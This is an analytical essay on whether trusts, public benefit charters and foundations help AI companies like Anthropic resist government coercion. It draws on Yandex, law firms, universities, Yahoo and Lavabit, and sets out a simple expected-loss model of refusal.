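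That November Yandex proposed a Public Interest Foundation, which Cordell (2019) describes as an attempt to settle the ownership dispute. The foundation would receive Yandex's "golden share", a single share with special voting rights held by the state-owned bank Sberbank. The foundation could stop any investor from acquiring 10 percent or more of the company, whereas Sberbank could only intervene at 25 percent. It could also veto the sale of important intellectual property and the transfer of Russian users' personal data to foreign companies. According to *Russia's Yandex Proposes New Governance Structure Amid Kremlin Pressure*, all 11 members of the foundation's board would be Russian citizens. Most came from universities and business or educational bodies, and three came from Yandex's management.

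On paper, the foundation resembled Anthropic's trust. Each held one special share with no claim on profits, each was supposed to serve the public, and neither gave officials a seat. But according to a report in the newspaper Vedomosti, cited by Meduza (2019), Yandex negotiated the foundation's structure in detail with members of President Putin's administration, and the Kremlin approved it. Stanovaya (2019), a Russian political analyst, concluded that the deal gave the state greater control over the company.

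Yandex also benefited from the deal. The sponsor withdrew the bill, foreign investors kept their shares, and the founder, Arkady Volozh, went on running the company. The alternative might have been a forced sale, in which case the foundation protected the investors for a little over two years in return for moderate concessions.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Nasdaq suspended trading in Yandex's shares, and the European Union sanctioned Volozh. The Dutch parent finished selling its Russian businesses to Russian buyers in July 2024 for about $5.4 billion. Russian rules required a discount of at least half because the seller came from an "unfriendly" country. The parent kept a few businesses abroad, renamed itself Nebius and now rents out computing power for AI.

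According to Interfax's *Public Interest Foundation to remain owner of 'golden share' in Russian Yandex*, the companies planned for the Dutch parent to buy back and cancel the foundation's existing golden share, and for the foundation to receive a new one in the Russian holding company. A managers' fund would hold a second special share with its own vetoes. The foundation thus outlasted the foreign investors, whose position it had helped preserve. Nothing suggests that the foundation caused the break-up, which the war and the sanctions explain well enough.

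Yandex's experience shows that a government can gain influence through an oversight body without abolishing it or appointing its members directly. A threatened company may propose the arrangement itself, because its owners would lose less from a foundation than from a forced sale. The United States used a similar device in June 2025, when it obtained a golden share in US Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company.

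An administration could make Larkfield a comparable offer by promising to lift its ban on dealing with military suppliers if Larkfield's trust reserved a seat for a national security expert acceptable to the ministry. The new trustee might be well qualified, and the trust's powers would look the same on paper. But Larkfield would not have withstood the pressure, because its trust would no longer choose its members freely.

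The comparison between Yandex and Anthropic has limits. Yandex could not expect a Russian court to protect it from the Kremlin, while Anthropic obtained an injunction 17 days after it sued. Yandex also designed its foundation partly to satisfy the state, whereas Anthropic created its trust before its dispute with the Pentagon. A trust that already has members and published rules should be harder for officials to capture than one they help design, though Anthropic's trust still had a vacancy in October.

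### Law firms and universities

In early 2025 President Trump signed orders against law firms associated with his political rivals. States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2026) explains that the orders sought to strip the firms' lawyers of security clearances, restrict their access to federal buildings and cancel their government contracts. The orders also threatened the contracts of the firms' clients, much as Hegseth later threatened companies that dealt with Anthropic. ABC Audio (2026) reports that several firms told the courts the orders would effectively bankrupt them.

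Four law firms sued, and all four won in the trial court. Judge John Bates found in *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025) that the administration had targeted the firm because of its causes, its clients and a lawyer it once employed. The US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) struck down the entire order against WilmerHale, which has about 1,200 lawyers.

Nine other firms made deals with the administration, promising a total of $940 million in free legal work, according to Wikipedia's *Targeting of law firms and lawyers under the second Trump administration*. Of the nine, only Paul Weiss had received an order. *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II* records that the administration revoked the order after the firm agreed to provide $40 million in legal services.

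Universities also split between resisting and settling. In April 2025 Harvard rejected demands that included outside audits of its departments and changes to its hiring and admissions. The government froze more than $2 billion of research funding, and later tried to stop Harvard from enrolling foreign students. Harvard sued, and in September Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the freeze was unlawful retaliation for speech. Columbia, which had lost $400 million in grants and contracts, agreed in July to pay $221 million and accept an independent monitor, and recovered most of its funding.

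| Institution | Legal form | What it faced | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale, Susman Godfrey | Partnership | Executive order | Sued | Won in the trial court; the government appealed |
| Paul Weiss | Partnership | Executive order | Settled | Order revoked |
| Eight other law firms | Partnership | Possible order | Settled | No order |
| Harvard | Charity with a self-perpetuating board | Funding freeze | Sued | Won in the trial court; the government appealed |
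| Columbia | Charity run by trustees | Loss of grants and contracts | Settled | Most funding restored |

#### What explains the split

Legal form does not explain why some institutions resisted the government and others settled. American law firms are owned by their lawyers because professional rules in nearly every state bar outside investors, so the firms that sued and those that settled had much the same structure. Harvard and Columbia are both charities with no stockholders, and their boards serve an educational mission. Protection from investors therefore does not ensure that an institution will refuse a government's demands.

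Wealth does not explain the law firms' choices either. Kirkland & Ellis and Latham & Watkins, the two American firms with the highest revenues, both settled. The source of a firm's income probably mattered more. Many of the firms that settled earn much of their money from mergers and other large transactions, and clients who need a regulator's approval may avoid a firm that is fighting the president. Susman Godfrey, by contrast, specialises in lawsuits. A law firm's partners can also leave and take their clients with them. Brad Karp, then chairman of Paul Weiss, told colleagues that competitors were already trying to recruit the firm's lawyers and clients. OpenAI's board faced a similar threat from its staff in 2023.

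Money may have mattered more for the universities. Harvard's endowment of about $53 billion was more than three times Columbia's, though donors restrict how both universities can spend much of their endowments.

Receiving an order may also have made firms more likely to sue, because an order gives a judge something definite to suspend. Four of the five firms that received one sued. The fifth settled, as did eight firms that had not received one. Perkins Coie sued on 11 March 2025 and won a temporary restraining order the next day, although the early restraining orders for Perkins Coie and two other firms left the suspension of security clearances in place. A firm that only expected an order would struggle to get relief as quickly. But comparing firms that received orders with those that did not exaggerates the effect, because the administration had no need to issue orders against firms that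 settled early.

Leadership explains some of the remaining difference, but nobody can say how much. Karp and the heads of the firms that sued faced similar orders but judged the danger differently. Leadership could also explain Amodei's refusal at Anthropic, but that is just as hard to test.

#### Where the disputes stand

The government still defends its orders, arguing that the lower courts are encroaching on the president's power to address racial discrimination and national security risks at certain law firms. Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders After Reversal* reports that the Justice Department told the appeals court in March 2026 that it would drop its appeals, then changed its mind within a day. The court heard argument on 14 May, and the firms' victories still stood in late July, when Law & Crime reported on a related case. The government also appealed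 against Harvard's victory, and in February 2026 Trump said he wanted $1 billion from the university.

The firms that settled still faced further government demands. The American Bar Association, which had sued to stop the campaign against law firms, asked the White House for records about Boris Epshteyn, a personal lawyer to Trump who negotiated the deals without holding a government job. The Justice Department responded by demanding similar records from the firms. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *DOJ Subpoenas 14 Law Firms Over Trump Executive Orders and Deals* reports that the department issued the subpoenas on 1 July and also sought to question the firms' leaders under oath. *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* (Masnick, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that some of the firms feared a new executive order if they resisted.

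Masnick concludes that the firms should never have given in. The subpoenas are weak evidence for that, because the firms that sued received them too. The firms that settled also avoided more than a year of litigation, and it is unclear how much of the promised free work they have done. But they did not get lasting security, because the president could still issue the orders they had settled to avoid. Anthropic accepted a similar uncertainty in June 2026, when Lutnick lifted the export controls but reserved the right to restore them.

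These cases suggest that an AI company's sources of income, and the people who could leave it, will affect how it responds to a government more than its charter will. They cannot show that an oversight body makes no difference, because none of the law firms had one. The law firms also had a stronger legal position than an AI company would. Courts have long protected lawyers' choice of clients and causes, but they have not settled whether an AI company's use restrictions count as speech. Harvard and Columbia relied on federal research money far more than Anthropic relied on its Pentagon contract.

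### Yahoo and Lavabit

In 2007 Yahoo, then one of the largest email providers, received a broad demand for users' communications under a new surveillance law. Yahoo had no governing trust or public benefit purpose, but it believed the demand was unconstitutional and challenged it in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which normally meets in secret. It lost in 2008. According to The Washington Post, the government then threatened to fine Yahoo $250,000 a day if it did not comply.

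ITPro's *Yahoo reveals fine threats of up to $250,000 by US government* reports that the threatened daily fine would have doubled every week. After twelve weeks the total would have passed $7 billion, roughly Yahoo's annual revenue. Yahoo complied and later lost its appeal.

A version of the ruling in Yahoo's case appeared in 2009, but it concealed which company was involved, according to Silicon Republic. Yahoo could not tell its users that it had resisted until the court unsealed about 1,500 pages in 2014. Other technology companies learned of the case much sooner. With the court's permission, officials showed them documents from it to persuade them to hand over their own customers' information, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*, so Yahoo's resistance ended up helping the government obtain their cooperation.

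Lavabit was a Texas email service with about 400,000 users, owned and run by Ladar Levison. In June 2013 a court ordered it to help the FBI record who was exchanging messages with one user, later identified as Edward Snowden, who had just revealed the government's surveillance programmes. When Levison did not cooperate, the FBI demanded the encryption keys that protected every user's traffic. He offered to collect the information about the one account himself, but officials refused because they would have had to rely on him.

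Levison first delivered the keys as 11 pages of tiny print. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable electronic copy, which he did after two days. He then closed Lavabit, so the FBI had no further messages to intercept. A gag order prevented him from telling his users why. An appeals court upheld the contempt ruling in 2014 because he had not raised his main arguments in the lower court. It therefore never decided whether the government could demand keys that exposed every user.

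#### Fines and closure

Judges upheld the demands on Yahoo and enforced those on Lavabit, so by a legal baseline both companies faced lawful commands rather than coercion. Their cases show what happens when a company loses in court and still objects. A large cash reserve helped Anthropic endure the loss of government customers, but it would only delay the result in such a case, because a judge can raise a fine until no company can pay it.

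Levison could close Lavabit because he owned it. Closing a large AI company would be much harder. Under Delaware law, dissolving a corporation normally requires the board and holders of a majority of the voting stock to approve, and the directors would be wiping out many people's invested savings. PBC directors could at least argue that closure served the public benefit. During OpenAI's crisis in 2023, an executive accused the board of letting the company die, and one director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission", but opposition from employees kept that view from being tested.

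Closure would also achieve less at an AI company than it did at Lavabit, where the FBI wanted messages that users had not yet sent. An AI company's model would still exist after the company closed, and a buyer, a creditor or the government might obtain it. Copies already installed on military computers would keep working. Destroying the model to defeat a valid order could be a crime. If officials wanted to keep a model off the market, as they did in June 2026, closing the company would help them do so.

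Withdrawing one product is a milder form of closure. If officials demanded a version of Larkfield's model without safeguards, Larkfield might withdraw the model from all customers instead. This would work as a refusal only if the order did not also require Larkfield to keep supplying the model, and a Defense Production Act order might require that.

#### Secrecy and oversight

Secrecy like that in Yahoo's case is a problem for trusts and foundations, which can influence a company's response to a demand only if someone tells them about it in time. A gag order or classified demand may allow a company to tell its lawyers and the staff needed to comply, but an outside trustee does not obviously belong to either group. The chief executive might then have to comply, or fight in court, without telling the trustees who are supposed to judge whether the company is keeping to its mission.

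Larkfield could require at least one trustee to hold a security clearance. That trustee would be more likely to get permission to see a classified demand, although a clearance does not give access to every secret. But the government grants clearances and can revoke them, so the requirement would also give officials a say in who could serve.

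## The arguments that structure can or cannot resist a state

There have been too few disputes so far to settle whether a trust or a charter helps a company refuse a government, so both sides rely heavily on argument. Sceptics argue that no arrangement inside a company can match the power of a state. Defenders reply that the right arrangement can make the consequences of refusal bearable. The sceptics' argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw, while the defenders' argument depends on conditions that Anthropic and OpenAI only partly meet.

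### The sceptical argument

The sceptical argument runs as follows:

1. A corporate structure allocates power among people inside a company.
2. A state acts on the company from outside.
3. Directors must obey a valid legal order, whatever structure they work under.
4. Where the law does not require obedience, the state can raise the cost of refusing until the company fails.
5. Therefore, no corporate structure can enable a company to resist a state.

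Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, comes close to this conclusion when he writes that "even the most principled corporate document cannot constrain state power". He is discussing the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, a 79-page description of the values it wants Claude to have. The constitution encourages Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. But it does not cover some specialised models, and Anthropic told TIME that it would not necessarily train the military's models on the same document. Abiri concludes that the constitution played no part in the dispute with the Pentagon, and that the real limits were in the contract. He is probably right about the constitution, but a trust chooses some of the people who oversee the company's contracts, so the sceptic needs the premises above to reach the same conclusion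 about trusts.

#### Power inside the company

Corporate structures mostly allocate power inside a company. OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general are an exception, because they let outsiders enforce its mission.

But an internal rule can change how an organisation deals with outsiders. An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, so foreign governments have to consider what the Senate will accept as well as what the president wants. If Larkfield's chief executive could not lift its ban on selecting weapons targets without the trustees' consent, the defence ministry would have to persuade the trustees too, or find a threat that frightened them.

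#### Pressure from outside

A company's governing structure can include people with ties to the state. Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) argues that the establishment gained a role in governing Anthropic without having to buy it, because one of the four trustees, Richard Fontaine, runs a national security think tank. When Anthropic announced his appointment, it listed his posts at the National Security Council and the State Department, and his four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon.

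But former officials do not take orders from current ones. Fried and Reiter list Fontaine among the trustees in January 2026, a month before Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Nobody outside the company knows what he advised, but his presence did not prevent the refusal.

Investors can also prompt the state to act. Masnick (2026) reports that Amazon alerted the government to the jailbreak that led to June's export controls, and it did not need voting shares to do that.

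A government could also take a board seat openly. In 2024 McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggested that regulators might appoint one or a few directors at AI companies, or send observers to board meetings. They wanted to improve safety, and compared the idea to a proposal to give banking regulators a special share in the most important banks. During a dispute with the government, however, such a director might hear the board discuss how large a loss the company could bear. Unless strict confidentiality rules kept that figure from other officials, they could threaten the company with a slightly larger loss.

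*Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) describes a more drastic way for the government to gain control. The Constitution lets it take private property, including shares, if it pays just compensation. In Porcaro's example, a company has 100 million shares worth $2 each. Seizing all of them would cost $200 million, but 51 percent would be enough for control and would cost $102 million. Control of Anthropic might cost far less relative to its size, because two shares with no claim on profits, the trust's and the founders', together elect the whole board. A court would probably value those two shares above zero, since control is worth something, but perhaps far below the $1.4 trillion at which Anthropic hoped to list. Other stockholders might have a weak claim to compensation, because they invested in a company whose directors could already put its purpose ahead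 of their returns.

Porcaro thinks a seizure may be unlikely in the near future. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. Judges might also be suspicious of a plan to take a company without paying for most of it, and engineers could leave. But his point about price is serious. Anthropic separated control from financial ownership partly to keep investors from gaining control, and this may have made control cheaper for a government to take. Many founder-controlled companies have the same weakness. The sceptic is therefore wrong to assume that the state always acts from outside the company, but the possibility that it could take control from inside makes mission-driven structures look weaker.

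#### Valid orders

Directors must obey a valid order whatever their company's structure. Defenders of structure have no argument that it helps a company resist an order the courts uphold. At most, structure affects whether the company challenges the order before obeying it.

But Anthropic was legally free to refuse the ultimatum that Hegseth gave it in February 2026. He threatened consequences if it refused, and someone at Anthropic had to decide whether to accept them. A company's structure determines who makes that decision, whom they must consult and who can dismiss them for it. The Pentagon's contract demands and the White House's request to OpenAI also left the companies legally free to refuse. The duty to obey the law therefore leaves a lot of room for structure to matter, and the sceptic has to rely on the claim that the state can always threaten worse consequences.

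#### Raising the price until the company fails

Some newspapers have resisted a state, even though a determined government with the legislature behind it could ruin almost any company. That power alone therefore does not show that a company cannot resist. In 1971 the New York Times stopped printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, when a court ordered it to. It then won in the Supreme Court and resumed.

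Whether a company can withstand coercion depends on how much pressure officials can apply in practice. They need legal authority to impose a penalty, and a court can find that they lack it. They may also need the company's product themselves. If a penalty hurts other businesses, as Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic threatened to, those businesses may side with the company.

A sceptic could retreat to the weaker claim that structure makes little difference because courts, cash and customers matter much more. The events of 2026 fit this claim much better than the original one. An ordinary company with Anthropic's reserves and as little dependence on the Pentagon would have been in nearly as strong a position.

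### The argument for structure

The opposing argument combines points from several writers:

1. A mission-driven structure gives directors legal cover to accept losses for the sake of the mission.
2. It stops investors from replacing directors who accept those losses.
3. It makes the company's promises public, so breaking them is costly.
4. It ties the company's hands in bargaining, so officials gain less from a threat.
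5. Therefore, a company with such a structure is more likely to refuse, and officials are less likely to threaten it.

Each premise has to be true even if investors can override the structure, if founders control the company regardless of it, and if the state is willing to punish a company for refusing its demands.

#### Legal cover

PBC directors can lawfully accept a large loss for the public's sake, but they are equally free to give in to a government. Fried and Reiter point out that Anthropic's directors don't have to ignore profit on any subject. The trust has the same three aims that the directors must balance, so the trustees could favour investors every time without departing from the trust's purposes. OpenAI's directors have firmer instructions, because they may consider only the mission on safety and security.

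Founders who share ownership with outside investors probably gain the most from legal protection. Craigslist's two controlling stockholders had enough votes but still lost to eBay in court. PBC status, which Delaware did not yet offer, would have given them a much better defence.

Legal protection for directors does not shield a company from officials, who can hurt it without suing them. Being a public benefit corporation (PBC) may also make capital more expensive. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors could discount Anthropic's stock because it is a PBC, particularly if something like the Pentagon dispute draws attention to that status.

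A discount of this kind may help by deterring the investors who would be quickest to complain. Anthropic's prospectus warned of losses from government action, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), so people who bought the stock after that warning are probably more willing than most to tolerate such losses.

#### Protection from investors

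Some of Anthropic's backers blamed Amodei for the dispute with the Pentagon, so a board that investors could easily replace might have behaved differently. How well the structure protects directors depends partly on investors' power to override it.

Jesse Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, "I expect the guardians will back off" if investors strongly object to the trustees' plans. Eldar and Ørberg, writing for Bloomberg Government, think the Pentagon dispute suggests that investors are keeping the override for extreme circumstances and will not use it to direct ordinary business. The dispute cannot show who is right, because the public would have seen much the same events whether the trustees were ignoring the override or avoiding anything that might provoke investors to use it.

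Investors can also have smaller powers, such as a say in particular decisions. Fried and Reiter found that under Anthropic's charter in early 2026, some decisions could require approval from either a director chosen by investors or 61 percent of the board. The four directors whom the trust could elect made up only 57 percent, so they could block such a decision but not make it alone. They could therefore turn down a new contract if it came before the board. But a company under pressure may also need to borrow money or sell part of its business, and the other directors might withhold their consent until the company gave in to the government. According to loops, the rule was no longer in the charter by October.

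OpenAI's investors have a weaker power. According to Fried and Reiter, holders of two-thirds of the shares outside the foundation can remove a third of the directors within 12 months. The foundation could presumably appoint replacements with the same views, but turnover in the middle of a dispute would be disruptive.

Founders can get similar protection without adopting a mission. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, which usually gives founders most of the votes. Now that Anthropic is listed, its founders could outvote the public investors even if the trust did not exist. The trust would matter if the founders wanted to give in to the government, or after they had left, but neither situation has yet arisen publicly.

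Neither a trust nor founder control can stop the government from frightening away staff, customers and suppliers, who can leave without a vote.

#### Public promises

A company that publicly promises to limit how customers use its models may lose employees and sales if it breaks the promise. The R Street Institute argues that lasting commitments of this kind make American AI companies more trustworthy to allied governments and foreign customers. A board under pressure from officials would then have to weigh the harm of giving in against the harm of refusing.

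Companies are often willing to bear the consequences of breaking a public promise. Abiri recalls that in 2024 Sam Altman called advertising in AI "uniquely unsettling" and a last resort for OpenAI. In January 2026 the company announced personalised advertisements. A broken promise also has to be noticed before it can hurt a company's reputation. Users would soon see advertisements in ChatGPT, but few people outside the Pentagon could tell whether a model on a classified network was helping with surveillance.

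Any company can make a public promise, with or without a trust or a majority founder. A trust might make the promise more believable if the trustees had to approve any change to it. An investor override would make it less believable, because investors could remove the trustees before changing the promise. A founder's promise depends on the founder not changing their mind.

A government that punishes companies for holding firm may even prefer to threaten one known for its promises. If Larkfield had campaigned against automated weapons for years and then dropped its ban under pressure, other suppliers would learn more from that than from seeing a company with no stated principles give in. R Street thinks the industry has already learned from the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic that safety limits are negotiable under enough pressure.

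#### Tied hands

The idea that a company can gain by binding itself comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he considered bargains in which both sides would prefer many possible outcomes to no agreement. Each side would concede a little more rather than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other, so they have no obvious place to stop. If one negotiator makes it impossible for themselves to concede any more, the other side must accept those terms or get nothing. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling quotes his own summary: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

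One way to do this is to give the decision to someone with different interests. Suppose Larkfield's charter forbids anyone to lift the targeting ban without the trustees' consent, requires the trustees to deliberate for 90 days, and bars them from owning shares. If the ministry demands an answer by Friday, the chief executive can truthfully claim to have no power to agree. Fried warned Gioino that needing the trust's support can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. The same delay would help a company facing a short deadline.

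A company can deter a threat by tying its own hands only if officials know about the restriction before they commit themselves and the company cannot remove it quickly. Anthropic met neither condition in February 2026. It had not published the trust agreement, and because the trust had no veto over contracts, Amodei was probably free to sign. His refusal is therefore weak evidence about whether this tactic works.

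An investor override makes the restriction easier to remove, because officials who know about it can pressure the investors to use it. Founder control has a similar drawback. A founder with most of the votes may be very stubborn but can still change their mind quickly, so officials might reasonably keep up the pressure.

Governments can also bind themselves to a position. Hegseth had made the all-lawful-uses term standard for the Pentagon's AI contracts and given Anthropic a deadline, so he could not easily back down. R Street cites an Axios report that an under secretary of defense was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal when Hegseth posted the designation online. If both sides commit themselves to terms the other cannot accept, they may fail to reach an agreement that both wanted.

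A government can also use a contract to prevent a supplier from withdrawing its services. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes Project Nimbus, Israel's $1.2 billion cloud contract with Google and Amazon, which prevents the companies from denying service to particular government bodies or halting it because of a boycott. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that American officials were developing procurement rules that would require AI vendors to grant irrevocable rights for lawful government use. Once a company had signed such a clause, its trustees could not lawfully withdraw those rights, so they would have to object before it signed.

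Making it impossible for oneself to concede works best against an opponent who wants an agreement and has no other parties to consider. A defence ministry deals with many suppliers, and may accept a loss from punishing one if that persuades the rest to sign. A company that has made it impossible to concede cannot then avoid the punishment by changing its mind.

### A simple model of refusal

A simple model can show how much these considerations might matter. Let L be the loss that the government threatens to cause, and p the chance that a court or someone else prevents that loss. Let v be the largest expected loss that the company's controllers will bear to keep their commitment. The controllers are whoever makes the final decision, such as the chief executive, the founders or the board.

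Assume for now that the government will certainly carry out its threat, and that timely relief would prevent the whole loss. If the company refuses, its expected loss is (1 − p) × L. It therefore refuses when:

(1 − p) × L < v

A company's structure mainly affects v, the loss the company will accept before giving in. Legal cover and protection from dismissal raise v because they let directors accept a larger loss without risking a lawsuit or their seats. An override lowers v. Public promises also raise it if the company would lose staff or customers by giving in.

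Suppose there are two versions of Larkfield, each worth $100 billion. The controllers of the conventional version are willing to bear an expected loss of up to $5 billion, while those of the mission-driven version are willing to bear up to $20 billion. These figures, like the others in the table, are invented.

| Change in the threat | L | p | Expected loss | Conventional (v = $5 billion) | Mission-driven (v = $20 billion) |
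|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $12 billion | 0.5 | $6 billion | Gives in | Refuses |
| Larger loss | $30 billion | 0.5 | $15 billion | Gives in | Refuses |
| Much larger loss | $60 billion | 0.5 | $30 billion | Gives in | Gives in |
| $30 billion loss, with relief less likely | $30 billion | 0.2 | $24 billion | Gives in | Gives in |

The mission-driven company can withstand a larger threatened loss than the conventional company, but it still gives in if the loss is large enough. With a 50% chance of relief, the conventional company gives in once the threatened loss reaches $10 billion, and the mission-driven company at $40 billion. With a 20% chance, those thresholds drop to $6.25 billion and $25 billion.

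The structure changes the outcome only when the expected loss is at least $5 billion but less than $20 billion. If the loss is smaller, both companies refuse, and if it is larger, both give in. An observer who saw only very mild or very severe threats would conclude that structure made no difference, even though it quadrupled the loss the controllers would accept before giving in.

The model describes the effect of a high v, but it cannot show that a trust or charter produced it. A determined founder could give a conventional company a v of $20 billion, and a mission-driven company could have a v close to zero for this ban if its trustees approved of automated targeting.

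#### When a larger threat is easier to stop

The table varies L and p separately, but in practice they may be linked. The ministry has to threaten at least $40 billion to make the mission-driven company give in when p is 0.5. It probably cannot do that by withholding its own purchases, so it must interfere with Larkfield's other customers, and judges may be more willing to stop that interference. If a $60 billion threat raised the chance of relief from 0.5 to 0.7, the expected loss would be $18 billion and the mission-driven company would refuse.

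The measures against Anthropic fit this pattern, since the ban on commercial dealings soon failed in court while the narrower exclusion under section 4713 survived its first review. A structure that raises v may push officials towards measures that are harder to defend in court. This helps the company only while courts are willing to intervene and do so quickly.

#### The risk of ruin

Expected losses can be misleading when the company might not survive. Suppose the ministry could destroy Larkfield, so that L is $100 billion, but a court would stop it nine times out of ten. The expected loss is only $10 billion, so by the formula the mission-driven company should refuse. Its trustees might still hesitate to accept a one-in-ten chance of losing the company and their means of pursuing the mission. Under a more cautious rule, they would also consider whether the company could survive the full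 loss.

Cash reserves help a company withstand government coercion in two ways that a charter does not. A richer company can survive a larger loss, and it can wait longer for a court to grant relief that would come too late for a poorer one.

### What it costs the state to carry out a threat

A threat may also be a bluff. If q is the chance that officials carry it out, the company's expected loss becomes q × (1 − p) × L. In the last row of the table, both versions of Larkfield faced an expected loss of $24 billion and gave in. If the chance that the ministry would act were only 50%, the expected loss would fall to $12 billion. The mission-driven company would then refuse, while the conventional one would still give in.

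A ministry that depends on Larkfield's model has a reason not to exclude the company, because its own staff would lose the model. It should carry out the threat only if it gains more than it loses, for example by removing a supplier it distrusts or by frightening other suppliers into signing.

The Pentagon depended heavily on Claude in early 2026. Citing press reports, Abiri writes that the military was still using it during the war with Iran, despite the government-wide ban, for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. The military could not easily remove Claude from its classified systems. This dependence did not stop Hegseth from designating Anthropic, but it may help explain why Trump allowed six months for the Pentagon to phase out the company's products. The delay made the threat easier to carry out. Amodei gave up some of the company's bargaining power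 by offering to help the Pentagon change suppliers, which would have made the threat easier still to carry out.

Competitors also make it easier for the government to exclude a company. Fried and Reiter expect companies without mission guardians to rush to take profitable business that a company with guardians turns down. When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, it could turn to xAI and OpenAI. Excluding a company would be much harder for the government if every leading developer insisted on the same restriction, but adopting a trust at one company does not achieve that.

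A company should not rely too much on being indispensable, because officials who cannot do without its model may compel the company to supply it, as the Pentagon threatened to do under the Defense Production Act. They would lose much less by carrying out that threat than by giving up the model. In the emergency that Porcaro imagines, the government would go further and take control of the company, and the more it needed the model, the more it would gain by doing so.

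## Whether a private company should be able to refuse an elected government

Making it easier for a company to refuse a government is useful only if the company has good reason to refuse. The elected government may be right in such a dispute, and arrangements that protect Anthropic's two bans could equally protect a company with worse principles.

Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, separates three charges against the company. The charge of naivety is a prediction that a state will always crush a company that tries to set conditions. The charge of hypocrisy is that people who had long wanted government control of AI objected when they got it. This is easy to answer, because someone can want Congress to pass safety laws for every developer without accepting whatever a defence secretary demands of one developer. The anti-democratic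 charge, that a private company has no business telling an elected government what it can do, is harder to answer.

### The case for the government

An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) argued that elected leaders and their civilian appointees bear responsibility for the use of force and answer to voters, while contractors do not. Companies had supplied radar, jet engines and GPS without getting a veto over their military use. If a defence secretary uses a weapon badly, Congress can question him and cut his budget, and voters can replace the president who appointed him. Voters have no such remedy if Anthropic's trustees wrongly keep a useful tool from soldiers, because the trustees choose their own successors.

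This argument is stronger when the armed forces already depend on the supplier. O’Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, presents the view of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court. She argues that a company that sells into the defence system and markets itself as indispensable cannot then decide when the country may use its technology to defend itself. Once officers have trained on a model and engineers have built other systems around it, a restriction that did not hinder the Pentagon when it signed the contract could prevent an operation.

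Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* reports that the Pentagon considers obeying the law the government's responsibility and does not think it belongs in a vendor's code. Officials already answer to courts and Congress for breaking the law. A supplier's ban makes the company another judge of their conduct, and nobody can appeal the company's decisions.

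The comparison with jet engines is imperfect, because engine makers do set limits, such as a maximum temperature. Amodei similarly objected to autonomous weapons because he thought today's models were too unreliable for the task. But an air force can choose to overheat an engine in an emergency and accept the risk. A supplier may know best whether its product is likely to fail, but that does not entitle it to decide whether the risk is worth taking.

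In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that addresses the administration's fear that a supplier might withdraw during an operation. Without government approval, companies may not disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the military depends on, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. These rules address much of O'Neill's concern and leave the company free to sell to everyone else, which makes a wider penalty harder to justify.

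### The case for the company

A company can decline a sale without being wiser than the government. Thayer, O'Neill's colleague, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. He objects to a company becoming part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". His objection would apply better to a company that revealed its restrictions only after the armed forces depended on it, or that cut off service without warning. Anthropic's two bans, by contrast, had been in its terms for two years, and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. If Thayer is right that a company may refuse the government's business, officials should not punish it for doing so.

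The company can also argue that "lawful" permits too much. Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill* quotes a Pentagon spokesman as saying that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Amodei objected to legal surveillance that uses purchased records. Both statements can be true if the two men mean different things by "surveillance", which is a good reason to define the term in a contract or a statute.

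The law on autonomous weapons is also loose. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 says such weapons must let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that this does not require a person to control the weapon. Someone can assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, and it can then operate by itself. Senior officials must normally approve a system before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need.

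The directive is the Pentagon's own policy, and NSPM-11 required Hegseth to update it within 90 days. Congress requires reports on the directive but has not written its standards into law. A supplier that agrees to all lawful uses therefore lets the Pentagon rewrite some of the rules that limit the Pentagon's own use. Voters elected the president who oversees those rules, but they cannot easily judge how officials apply them on classified networks.

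The broadest argument for letting a company refuse concerns the concentration of power. A government that wanted to watch its whole population used to need thousands of clerks and police officers, and some of them would refuse or talk to a reporter. An AI model could do much of that work with far fewer people. If so, a supplier's refusal could partly replace the refusals of those clerks and officers. Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, adds an economic reason for keeping companies independent, which is that America's technology industry needs the world to trust that it is free from government influence.

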